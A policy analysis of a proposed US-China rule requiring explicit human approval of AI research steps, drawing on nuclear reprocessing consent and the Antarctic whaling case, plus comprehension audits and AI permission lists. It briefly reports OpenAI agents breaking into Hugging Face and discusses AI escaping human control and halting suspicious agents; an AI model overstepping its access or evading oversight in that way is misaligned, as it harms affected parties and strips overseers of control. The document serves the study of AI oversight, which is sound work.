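Trump told CBS that China has no guardrails, which is wrong about Chinese policy. China's internet regulator included a loss-of-control scenario in its AI safety framework in 2024 and sharpened it in 2025, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* recounts. The third version, from September 2026, warns that AI has shown a self-accelerating trend that could take it beyond human control. But these frameworks are guidance, and an American president can't tell from them how much they slow down Chinese laboratories, which he has to weigh.

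Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, told CNBC in May that keeping the American lead in AI was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If he is right, each month of lead that the United States gives up also weakens its bargaining position, which raises v. In September he ruled out a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This could be the reasoning of a player in an assurance game who doubts the other side will pause, or an excuse from one who wouldn't pause in any case. The Center for American Progress notes both readings.

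In his speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the need for risk management would grow as AI advanced, and that the US and China had to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange of testing methods he proposed would not slow either side down.

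Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chip controls protect a lead, but they don't necessarily reduce what the leader gives up by signing an approval rule. If a shortage of chips already holds B to a pace of 0.75, B's approvals don't slow it further. By joining, A would then lose the full four months a year that its own approvals take, and in the table it would only break even. But the shortage would also make A's lead last much longer, so A might mind each lost month less.

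Beijing says the danger is real but refuses to slow down. In September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" could make cooperation on AI regulation harder. Global Times called the plan by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to contain Chinese AI an "unrealistic delusion", according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. Amodei had backed chip restrictions and measures to widen the American lead, so Beijing had some reason to hear a call for restraint as a call for China to fall further behind.

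Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, has published both halves of this position. In May Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a government research academy, cited Xi's instruction that speeding up AI development is a strategic question for China. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on the journal's website that a growing number of experts see loss of control as a real risk instead of science fiction. The article criticizes the American market-led approach for giving safety too little attention, and says the answer is to govern AI faster while developing it, never to refuse to develop it. It also objects to any country putting its own security above that of others.

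A few Chinese commentators go further. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued in a China Daily interview, *Superintelligence development* (2026), that safety should come first in developing superintelligence. The newspaper added that the views were not necessarily its own.

The Chinese text closest to the participation condition is a People's Daily article that Qiushi's website carried on 1 December. In it, Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, wants China to take an active part in global AI safety governance, provided that it protects its national security and development interests. Zhang does not speak for the negotiators, but Trump set a similar condition in his remark about a deep second position. Neither government has said how much risk reduction it would accept in exchange for giving up a month of progress. That number would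 decide whether either joins, and a negotiator has good reason not to reveal it.

### Developers who hold back only if others do

AI companies have been more specific about their conditions. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, Anthropic used to promise a pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise and does not commit the company to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

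The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower clause. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

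A state could adopt either condition. Under Anthropic's condition, A might restrain itself until its lead fell to three months, which in the running example would take 17 months. B would know this from the start and could plan for the day A stopped waiting for approvals. Under OpenAI's condition, A could loosen its procedure as long as it stayed a little stricter than B's. At a pace of 0.85 against B's 0.9, A would keep its lead for 140 months. The agreement would last longer under OpenAI's condition, but A would have to know how strict B is, and B could make its approvals look lighter or heavier than they are.

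The clauses are evidence that two leading developers treat a rival's conduct as a reason to do less themselves. Both companies also say they would accept a collective limit. The Center for American Progress quotes Anthropic's view that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in favor of coordinating to slow down as needed. Neither company had adopted a formal pause when the think tank published its report in September. This pattern fits an assurance game. But a company that preferred to race could write the same clauses, because it would seldom have to act on them.

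The company clauses are weaker evidence about states. A company answers to investors and can lose its customers to a competitor within weeks. A government can put all its laboratories under one approval rule, so that none falls behind the domestic rivals a company worries about most. But a government also has to consider its military standing, which no company policy has to weigh. The clauses concern safeguards such as security and testing, and barely cover how often a human must approve the next step. Anthropic also changed its commitment by publishing a new version, while a state that wanted easier terms would have to persuade the other parties, give notice of withdrawal or cheat.

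## Case-by-case and programmatic consent in nuclear cooperation

In the late 1970s, the United States had a say in what Japan and much of Western Europe did with spent fuel from their nuclear reactors. It decided on each shipment separately, a practice known as case-by-case consent, and these countries wanted easier terms. In the 1980s the United States switched, for favored partners, to programmatic consent, a single advance approval for 30 years of work. The two practices correspond closely to step-by-step approval and program authorization, and the United States used both with some of the same countries within a decade.

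### Why partners needed American consent

Spent fuel contains plutonium, which forms while a reactor runs. Reprocessing separates the plutonium chemically so that power companies can use it as new fuel. A government could also put it in a bomb, which takes only about 10 kilograms, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Evaluation Of Selected Features Of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law And Policy* (1980).

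Countries signed an agreement for cooperation before buying American fuel. Most of these agreements required American consent before a buyer could reprocess the fuel or send it abroad for reprocessing. This requirement continued after the sale, so a Japanese utility had to ask permission for fuel it had bought and used years earlier. The main exception was the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), whose nine members could reprocess within the Community without asking.

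For a long time, American officials approved partners' requests for consent, submitted on a form called the MB-10, "almost as a matter of course" (quoted in Greenberg, 2019, *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*). In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and they began to look harder at who was separating plutonium.

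### The dispute over Tokai

In April 1977, President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States as Japan was about to open a reprocessing plant at Tokai. Carter said he was not trying to impose his will on countries such as Japan that already had plants in operation. But Tokai had not started up, and Japan needed American consent to reprocess American fuel there.

The White House feared that its allies would build up several hundred tons of plutonium by 2000, according to declassified papers described in National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang*. Japan had almost no uranium and saw plutonium as its future energy source. After months of argument, the two governments reached a compromise in September 1977 that let the Tokai plant reprocess 99 tons of American fuel over two years. Washington then extended the approval three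 times, once for only six months, and by 1981 had raised the total to 149 tons, according to GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981).

In the terms used for AI, the Tokai approval was a program authorization limited in time and amount, so Japan's engineers did not need approval for each batch. But the plant was meant to run for decades, its permits lasted between six months and two years, and Japan could not be sure of getting the next one. By 1979 Gerard Smith, Carter's representative on nonproliferation, wanted to let Japan reprocess without asking for approval.

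### One request at a time

Approval was a formality until the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 set a procedure for it. Before approving a request, the Secretaries of Energy and State had to find that it would not significantly increase the risk of nuclear weapons spreading. Above all, they had to consider "timely warning," meaning whether the United States would learn that a country had diverted plutonium well before it could turn the plutonium into a bomb. The response window in an AI agreement is the same idea.

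The Act also made consent rights a condition of further fuel exports and required new agreements to cover foreign fuel used in American-supplied reactors. In return, Congress committed the United States to being a reliable supplier and handling requests promptly.

A typical request began with a utility whose storage pool was filling up. Its government applied to the US Department of Energy, which consulted the State and Defense Departments, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The department had to publish its decision at least 15 days before it took effect. It also had to send its reasons to two congressional committees and wait 15 days, counting only days when Congress was in session.

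The Carter administration added the condition that it would normally approve a request only if the applicant showed a physical need, meaning that it was running out of storage space and had made appropriate efforts to add more. A State Department official called approval a "last resort". Applications therefore described storage in great detail. According to one in the NRC files, the utility would be 27 spaces short of a full reserve for about six months with approval, and 97 spaces short without it. A Spanish request described in another NRC paper covered 20 fuel assemblies containing 29 kilograms of plutonium. When Washington approved a Swiss shipment to France, it warned in a letter, also in the NRC files, that the decision set no precedent.

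Even then, the approval covered only the shipment and the reprocessing. The plutonium had to stay with the British or French company that separated it until Washington separately approved its use or return. GAO counted the requests approved between March 1978 and February 1981.

| Country | Requests approved | Fuel elements | Plutonium expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 11 | 1,387 | 2,094 kg |
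| Sweden | 4 | 454 | 589 kg |
| Switzerland | 4 | 241 | 512 kg |
| Spain | 3 | 197 | 303 kg |
| Total | 22 | 2,279 | 3,498 kg |

There were fewer than eight approvals a year for four countries, while the hypothetical AI laboratory would need 64 in a quarter. The number of decisions can't have been the main burden in the nuclear case.

### What the partners said it cost them

The most common complaint was uncertainty. A utility had to buy fuel without knowing whether it would be allowed to reprocess it, and under the physical-need rule it could not find out until its spent-fuel pool was nearly full. One utility in the NRC files had signed its reprocessing contract in 1963, when the US government still regarded reprocessing as the normal way to dispose of spent fuel. In some countries, the law or public opinion allowed reactors to keep running only if there was a plan for the spent fuel, and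 that plan was reprocessing. France and Britain also stood to lose reprocessing contracts that one estimate valued at almost $3 billion over a decade.

Many Europeans saw the last-resort policy as an attempt to impose American views on reprocessing, and they had some grounds for this. An American policy paper in the NRC files proposes getting partners to commit to other ways of handling spent fuel, and then giving approvals in a way that would minimize the appearance of American acquiescence in reprocessing.

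Figures for how long reprocessing requests took are hard to find. GAO reported that a different approval, which American companies needed before helping with certain nuclear work abroad, took six and a half months on average. Two of those companies said they had lost a customer while waiting. Reprocessing requests may have taken more or less time.

The worst interruption came from a dispute over the cooperation agreement itself, not from any single request. The 1978 Act gave Euratom 30 days to agree to renegotiate its agreement so that Washington would gain a right of consent it had never had in Europe. Several members considered this a unilateral attempt to change a valid treaty, and Euratom missed the deadline. The United States stopped licensing fuel exports to all nine member countries from 9 April to 20 July 1978, when Euratom agreed to "discussions".

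The ban held up 23 shipments for 19 reactors, none of which shut down or slowed. But European fuel managers told GAO that it had further reduced their confidence in American supply and that they were looking harder for other sources. They particularly resented that their contracts still required them to pay for American enrichment services during the ban, and that some contracts barred them from substituting fuel from elsewhere.

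Carter had hoped that the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation would win other countries over to his view of plutonium. Its working group on supply instead concluded in 1980 that suppliers should, whenever possible, give consent before customers signed contracts and "in a more general manner" than case by case. Australia, a growing uranium exporter, soon announced that it would consider agreeing in advance to reprocessing for defined programs.

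GAO wanted to keep case-by-case review but drop the physical-need test. It favored keeping the review because countries had not agreed on how commercial reprocessing should proceed. Without the test, utilities could apply before they bought fuel and get an answer they could plan around. If GAO was right, unclear criteria and late answers hurt the partners more than case-by-case review itself did.

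### The turn to programmatic consent

In July 1981 President Reagan announced that the United States would not hinder reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programs where it posed no risk of spreading weapons. A year later, the State Department offered some partners long-term approvals "for the life of specific, carefully defined programs", though each successive agreement defined the programs less precisely.

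| Arrangement | What one approval covered | What still needed a separate American decision |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case consent, 1978–81 | One shipment and its reprocessing | Any use or return of the plutonium |
| Sweden, Norway and Finland, 1984–85 | 30 years of reprocessing at named plants in Britain and France | Return of the plutonium, and reprocessing at home |
| Japan, 1988 | 30 years of reprocessing and plutonium storage in Japan, and of reprocessing in Britain and France with the plutonium returned | Adding a plant in another country |
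| Euratom, 1996 | 30 years of reprocessing at any plant Euratom designated | None for reprocessing in the Community |

Japan had previously needed American permission for virtually every step, according to an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Japan, US renew nuke pact amid Japan plutonium stock concern*. The new agreement also covered plants that Japan had not yet built. To add one, Japan only had to notify the United States, which had 30 days to acknowledge receiving the notice. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Japan planned to fly home 25 tons of reprocessed fuel over 20 years.

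Japan's consent had conditions. International inspectors had to be able to account for the material, and Japan had to protect it against theft and tell the United States about each international transfer. Either side could suspend the consent to prevent a significant increase in the risk of proliferation or a threat to its own security. The agreement allowed this only in the most extreme circumstances, by a decision at the highest level of government, and to the smallest extent and for the shortest time necessary. The suspending party also had to consider the economic effects. If the United States ended the agreement and demanded its material back, it would have to pay the market price.

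Euratom obtained even more than Japan. Greenberg, a lawyer who thinks the whole policy went against the 1978 Act, writes that the Japanese agreement at least kept the required wording about American consent, but granted the consent in an accompanying document. The Euratom agreement dropped even the wording.

### Lost control and the plutonium stock

The Secretary of Defense and the NRC opposed the Japanese agreement, and majorities of both foreign affairs committees in Congress asked Reagan to renegotiate it or seek an exemption from the law. GAO's *B-230201* (1988), a legal opinion written for one of the committees, concluded that the agreement did not meet the Act's requirements. GAO argued that nobody could be confident that the United States would still have timely warning 30 years later, because technology, inspections and political relations could all change.

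The administration answered that if Japan decided to build a bomb, it would have to move key scientists and buy unusual equipment, and the United States would notice. It also saw no substantive difference between promising to approve each request that met certain conditions and approving everything in advance as long as the conditions held. GAO disagreed because separate requests made Japan wait for American officials to make a finding, which Congress and the public could see, whereas advance consent let reprocessing continue unless the executive branch decided to intervene.

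The same difference would matter for an AI rule. Under program authorization, work continues unless someone notices a problem and takes the politically awkward step of stopping it, whereas step-by-step approval halts work until an official agrees to let it continue.

GAO pointed out that the Act already allowed the two governments to write the conditions for approval into the agreement, so that Washington could decide individual requests quickly. Congress would still have had 15 days to review each request, but that delay matters little for fuel that is stored in a pool for years. In the running AI example, a 15-day wait before each of State A's 10-day steps would cut its pace to 0.4. The method would suit AI only for large steps, such as training runs lasting weeks, or if approvals came much faster.

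Gary Milhollin, a critic of the proposed US-Japan nuclear trade agreement, testified that the United States controlled more than 80 percent of Japan's plutonium and would be giving up that control. In the Wisconsin Project's *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan*, he agreed that the agreement would make trade more predictable for Japan, since the uncertainty was mainly about whether Washington would use its consent rights. He saw this uncertainty, which Japan complained about, as a source of American influence. A Senate resolution against the agreement failed by 53 votes to 30, and the agreement took effect in July 1988.

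Thirty years later, Japan had about 45 tons of separated plutonium. In *Make US-Japanese nuclear cooperation stable again* (2018), Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, and Sokolski estimated that this was enough for nearly 9,000 bombs, assuming about five kilograms each. They wanted Japan to freeze its plans for a much larger reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, then more than 20 years behind schedule. American officials were privately pressing Tokyo to reduce the stock, but they had no pending request to refuse, so their formal options were suspension under the strict clause or ending the agreement. In July 2018 the agreement continued past its initial 30-year term, and either side can now end it on six months' notice (The Japan Times, 2018). Japan then announced a policy of reducing the stock.

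Case-by-case consent might not have prevented the buildup. Between 1978 and 1981, the supposedly strict years, the United States approved Japanese shipments containing about 0.7 tons of plutonium a year. Thirty years at that rate would have produced about 22 tons in Britain and France, not counting Tokai. Japan also used less plutonium than planned, especially after the 2011 Fukushima accident shut its reactors. Separate approvals would have given Washington regular chances to ask why Japan needed more plutonium than it was using. It is uncertain how often Washington would have refused, because refusing an ally whose storage pools are full is difficult under any procedure.

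### South Korea's complaint

South Korea generates much of its electricity in nuclear plants, but under its 2015 agreement with the United States it has to negotiate for consent to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel covered by the agreement. Japan has that consent in advance. Washington has had reasons for caution. South Korea ran a secret weapons program in the 1970s, and in 2004 it disclosed that its scientists had done small enrichment and plutonium experiments without telling inspectors. It also promised in a 1992 joint declaration with North Korea not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants, though North Korea has long since broken that declaration.

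Many South Koreans now regard the restriction as unfair as well as inconvenient. In July 2026, after Washington showed it was willing to let Saudi Arabia pursue enrichment, The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) complained of inconsistency. The Saudi agreement was in doubt a day after it was signed, when Trump made it conditional on Saudi recognition of Israel. But the editorial's complaint did not depend on the Saudis enriching any uranium, because Washington had already offered a country with no nuclear power industry something it withheld from Seoul.

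Seoul's position has improved on paper. After a summit in October 2025, South Korea and the United States issued a joint fact sheet in November that covered Seoul's bid for enrichment and reprocessing rights and its plan for nuclear-powered submarines. Formal talks opened in Seoul on 2 June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). The second round was due in July but still had no date at the start of October, although the two presidents had just agreed to move faster (The Korea Times, 2026, *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement*).

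On 29 October an American official told reporters in Seoul that he saw opportunities for cooperation on enrichment and reprocessing but had "a lot of issues" to work through (Korea JoongAng Daily, *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*). *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, cites a report from the next day that quoted a senior South Korean presidential official as saying the security talks remained on hold. The 2015 terms therefore still apply.

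South Korea has some bargaining power. It has promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, and its vice foreign minister told lawmakers that investment and security were closely linked. *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* (Park, 2026) reports that the American official at the October briefing described Korean companies as almost mandatory partners in the American plan to expand nuclear power. The participation condition still holds: Seoul is better off inside the agreement because leaving would put its fuel supply and its alliance at risk. But Seoul accepts the terms because it depends on the United States, and that dependence may be declining.

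Each concession also became an argument for the next one, and no partner that received programmatic consent went back to asking case by case. Greenberg thinks the modest agreements with Sweden and Norway invited demands from countries with weaker records. The parties to an AI rule should expect similar demands if they give one state programmatic approval. Other states would cite the exception in their own requests, and the parties would find it hard to justify refusing them without saying that they trusted some members less than others.

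### How much the other suppliers mattered

Washington could be only so strict with its partners because they could buy fuel elsewhere. By 1980 foreign enrichment plants had created a buyer's market, and the American plants were running at about 40 percent of capacity. GAO concluded that no country could use enrichment services to dictate to others anymore. To reassure its customers, the Department of Energy let them leave new contracts without penalty if the United States added legal conditions to its exports.

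The loss of business was smaller than the complaints suggest. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* found little evidence that the 1978 Act had cost American companies sales, although earlier restrictions, along with price, technology and politics, had contributed to their loss of reactor orders in Brazil and Iran between 1975 and 1977. Customers were slow to switch suppliers partly because their existing fuel would stay under American control even if they bought the next load elsewhere. Other suppliers also had consent rules, and later adopted a practice of not undercutting each other's refusals.

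Competition from other suppliers can explain only part of the US shift toward programmatic consent in the 1980s. Reagan disagreed with Carter about plutonium and wanted better relations with allies. The countries that received programmatic consent were also close partners with good nonproliferation records, and some already had reprocessing plants that Washington could do little to stop.

### Who approves whose work

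Nuclear cooperation differs from the proposed AI rule mainly in that one state approves another's work. When Washington took six months over a request, the delay hurt Japan's utilities, so the approver lost little by being strict, at least until customers looked for other suppliers. Under the AI rule each state might approve its own laboratories, and a government that took six months would be holding them back. It would therefore have a reason to answer quickly, or to let one approval cover a great deal of work.

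Seoul complains that a foreign government is too strict with South Korea, whereas State A would complain that State B was too lenient with itself, and A would have no consent to withhold. The closest AI equivalent of American nuclear fuel is advanced chips, which a state could sell on condition that the buyer's laboratories ask permission before each large training run. A buyer would probably resent that as much as Japan resented the Tokai permits, and would have a strong reason to make its own chips.

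An international body that approved training runs in every country would be closer to the nuclear case, because the approver would not be harmed by delays. It would need to provide what utilities asked for around 1980, which was criteria they could read before committing money and decisions in time to plan. If each state instead makes its own decisions, the other parties have to rely on its interpretation of what counts as approval.

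## Loose readings of "human approval"

A state that wants to avoid step-by-step approval can sign one broad authorization, call it explicit human approval, and point out that the rule never mentions individual steps. In the running example, a state that switched to 90-day programs in this way would, in half a year, gain 1.4 months on a rival that kept approving each step. To justify a response, the rival would first have to win an argument about what "explicit human approval" means.

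It is hard to prove that approving a whole program at once is defection, because the Beijing signatories did not specify how much one approval can cover, and a laboratory can honestly read their rule as allowing it. A broad reading becomes defection only when one approval covers so much that the rule no longer constrains the laboratory, and people will disagree about when that happens. Governments had a similar dispute over whaling for decades.

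### Permits for scientific whaling

Under the whaling convention of 1946, the International Whaling Commission sets catch limits that bind its members. In 1982 it adopted a moratorium that cut the limits for commercial whaling to zero. However, Article VIII lets any government permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on numbers and other conditions it "thinks fit". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the rest of the convention. The government must report each permit to the Commission at once and can revoke it at any time. The Commission's Scientific Committee can only review and comment on proposed permits. Each state therefore approves its own whalers, much as each state might approve its own AI laboratories.

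Japan objected to the moratorium, withdrew its objection in 1986, and began a research whaling program, JARPA, in the Antarctic the following season. JARPA killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. Japan began its successor, JARPA II, in November 2005 without waiting for the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA. The new program had an annual target of 850 minke whales, about twice the previous number, plus 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of its 2014 judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*.

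JARPA II had no end date. Japan explained that the program's main aim, monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem, required continuing research. The plan provided for a review after each six-year phase, and the first was not due until 2014. Japan issued the permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation that the government subsidized and supervised, so the approver was not independent of the applicant. The institute could legally sell the meat. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary subcommittee that the program was necessary "to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat."

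### What the Court could review

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, on 31 May 2010. Both countries had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, with reservations. Japan argued that one of Australia's reservations excluded this dispute, but the judges unanimously disagreed.

Japan also wanted the Court to defer to the government that had issued the permits. It first argued that the judges could ask only whether its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings it accepted a stricter test, whether the decision was objectively reasonable. The International Court of Justice held in *Whaling in the Antarctic* that a government may refuse a permit or attach conditions as it likes, but that whether the whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

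The Court asked whether the program involved scientific research, and whether its design and implementation were reasonable for achieving Japan's stated objectives. It declined to define scientific research, judge whether the objectives were worthwhile, or take a side on whaling policy, but it expected Japan to explain the basis for its decision.

Japan's explanations were weak. The two programs had largely the same objectives, yet the new one doubled the minke whale target. By Japan's own calculations, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year were too few to give the information the plan called for. The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on non-lethal methods. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, one using data from seven whales and the other from two. In March 2014 the Court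 ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them and issue no more for JARPA II.

Japan won on procedure, however, by thirteen votes to three. It had submitted its plan for review as the rules required, and the Court accepted permits with little detail because the multi-year plan supplied it. An AI regulator could likewise file every required document and still approve far too much.

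The Court also refused to let other members settle the meaning of Article VIII by vote. Australia relied on Commission resolutions that urged governments to permit killing whales only when other methods would not work. Many had passed without Japan's support, so the Court did not treat them as an agreed interpretation. If an AI agreement did not specify how fine-grained approval must be, a majority of the parties probably could not later impose step-by-step approval on a state that voted against it.

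Article VIII of the whaling convention ties each permit to a purpose, so the judges could compare that purpose with the number of whales killed. The AI rule states no purpose for "explicit human approval", so a court could do little more than check that a human had signed. The drafters could change this by requiring the approver to record why the approved work will not lead to a loss of control. They would also have to give a court or an arbitrator jurisdiction over disputes, because neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court's general jurisdiction.

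### How long the dispute took

The case took 46 months from Australia's application to the judgment. By then JARPA II had been running for more than eight years, and Japan had been whaling under research permits since 1987. The Commission received each permit, so the detection lag was close to zero, and the delay came entirely from the argument over what the permits were for.

In the running example, a state that approved by program while it waited for the ruling would gain 10.7 months during a 46-month case, compared with approving step by step. If State A read the rule this way, it would match State B's pace and still have its seven-month lead on the day of the judgment. If it kept approving step by step, it would be almost four months behind. An order to return to step-by-step approval would not undo the progress made in the meantime.

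The judgment did not end research whaling either. The Court expected Japan to take its reasoning into account in any future permits, and in late 2015 Japan returned to the Antarctic with a new program. It had a 12-year term and an annual target of 333 minke whales, so it did correct two of the features the judges had criticized.

Japan gave formal notice on 26 December 2018 that it would leave the whaling convention on 30 June 2019, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Japan's decision to quit the International Whaling Commission is officially confirmed* (2019). Its chief cabinet secretary said in a statement, quoted in VnExpress' *Japan to withdraw from International Whaling Commission*, that Japan would hunt commercially in its own waters and stop whaling in the Antarctic. Australia had sued to end the Antarctic hunt, but the Australian Government's *Japan to exit from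 International Whaling Commission and cease Southern Ocean whaling* (2018) called the withdrawal extremely disappointing.

The ruling alone does not explain why Japan left. Japan withdrew more than four years later, and it had also failed for decades to persuade the Commission to allow commercial whaling again. But the research permits had let Japan stay in a convention whose main rule it disliked, and the ruling made them less useful. In this way, a loose reading can keep a dissatisfied party in an agreement. If the parties to an AI agreement ruled out loose readings without reducing the approval burden, some of them might leave.

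### When a broad authorization is a real decision

JARPA II gives a fairly good list of what to look for in a broad authorization. The table applies four tests to AI research.

| | A real decision | A formality | JARPA II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The approver can name work that falls outside it | It covers "research on advanced models" | Four broad objectives, much like those of the first program |
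| Limits | They are close to what the plan needs, and change when the plan does | The laboratory never comes near them | 850 minke whales a year, even after a season in which the ships caught 103 |
| Expiry | It ends on a date or after a set amount of work, whichever comes first | It has no end, or renews itself | No end date |
| Power to stop | Someone outside the project reads the log and can halt the work that day | The approver hears about problems in an annual report | Only Japan could revoke a permit |

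Limits are the easiest of these to check from outside. In the 2012–13 season, Japan's whalers caught about an eighth of the minke whales they were permitted to kill. An equally loose authorization would let the hypothetical laboratory that plans three large training runs in a quarter carry out about 25. An inspector who compared the limit with the work at each renewal would quickly notice the gap, without knowing anything about the research.

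The power to stop is harder to judge, because an approver may have it on paper and never use it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers plan in advance how to cut off AI agents that behave suspiciously and, if necessary, shut them down. An approver could require such a plan before signing and ask for a rehearsal. The rehearsal might show, for example, that the laboratory needs two days to halt a training run.

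Instead of 64 decisions a quarter, the laboratory could have one authorization for its 60 experiments and three training runs, with a ceiling on computing power and a weekly check of the log. It would expire after 90 days or the third run. Internal use of the new model would need its own decision. If that decision stopped all work for five days, State B's pace would fall from 0.9 to about 0.86, and its gain over half a year on a rival that approves each step would fall from 1.4 months to 1.1. Program authorization therefore keeps most of its speed advantage when the authorization is a real decision. A state that insists on a vague or endless authorization probably wants something other than shorter waits.

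### Whether the approver understands the work

An authorization can pass all four tests even if the person who signed it did not understand it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, and that a company complies with the Beijing rule only if its people understand what they approve. If they are right, the dispute over granularity matters less, because a researcher who understands a 90-day program satisfies the rule better than one who signs 64 applications without reading them.

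Their remedy is an oral examination. Independent auditors who have spent months inside the company pick a piece of finished work, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and call in the people responsible at short notice. Those people have up to about 90 minutes to explain, without help from AI, what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. Somebody must be able to answer each important question, but no single person has to know everything. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field doesn't understand that.

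If the team fails an audit, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures suspend the unit's authority to release anything. An audit therefore causes almost no delay unless something is wrong.

The auditors would examine only a sample. If people fail to understand 25 percent of the work, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand 5 percent, the same chance requires 90 audits, more than the hypothetical laboratory has steps in a quarter. Random audits can catch a general loss of understanding, but they would easily miss a single badly understood training run, so the auditors would have to pick the riskiest work deliberately.

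### Falling numbers of review comments

To see whether people are paying less attention, Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in more than 2,000 open-source repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. They compared early 2024, before AI agents were in common use for coding, with the three quarters up to June 2026. In the later period, human reviewers wrote 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46 percent as many on changes with no visible AI use.

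The share of changes that got any human review fell much less. For changes without visible AI use, it stayed at about 80 percent. Reviewers kept signing off at the same rate but wrote about half as much per line, as one would expect if approval were becoming a formality. Among 42 accounts that submit huge numbers of changes, the share of changes with a human review fell from about 50 percent to below 30 percent, or to around 40 percent in repositories active throughout.

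Comments per line are an imperfect measure of attention because the number of lines grew so fast. The median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code than in early 2024. Combining this increase with the drop in comments per line gives a total number of comments roughly the same as before, or up to 30 percent higher. The estimate is crude because it combines a median with an overall average, but it suggests that reviewers are working about as hard as they used to while the amount of code has grown much faster. Some of the drop in comments per line could also be harmless, if AI tools now catch the small mistakes that people used to comment on, or if AI-written code is just longer.

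Open-source projects may differ from leading AI laboratories, but reports from inside the laboratories suggest the same. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also note that Anthropic counts Claude as leading a piece of work when a person supervises it and approves the output, whether or not that person understands the output.

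No laboratory has yet tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that their grading scheme is immature. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may be reluctant to fail it. This problem gets worse in an international agreement. If each government chose its own auditors, they could interpret "pass" as loosely as others interpret "approval". Foreign auditors would be stricter, but they would need months of access to a rival's code and plans, which is more disclosure than any approval file requires.

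### Lists of what AI may do without asking

A less burdensome idea is to have companies write down the permissions they already give. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, including a permission list. For each kind of action, such as changing production code, starting a training run or deploying a model, the company would state whether an AI system needs human review, what kind of review, and any notable exceptions. Companies that use AI agents must already decide these things, so the extra work is mostly documentation.

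Parties to an approval rule could exchange such lists when they join. State A would then learn that State B lets agents start training runs without asking anyone, and could object before B gained anything from this. Without a list, A might learn this only later, from B's results.

Chan and colleagues warn that practice may differ from the list if managers grant exceptions freely, and that the human approval it mentions may be perfunctory. They add that companies organize their work differently, so lists detailed enough to be useful may be hard to compare, and that detailed lists could reveal security weaknesses. General statements, for instance that no AI system may change production code on its own, are safer to publish, and auditors or governments could see the rest in confidence.

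Whaling suggests a further limit. Japan reported its permits for 26 years, but reporting them did not settle whether they were legitimate. A list lets the parties have the argument earlier, which helps when every month of dispute shrinks a party's lead, but they still need someone to decide it.

### When every step has a signature

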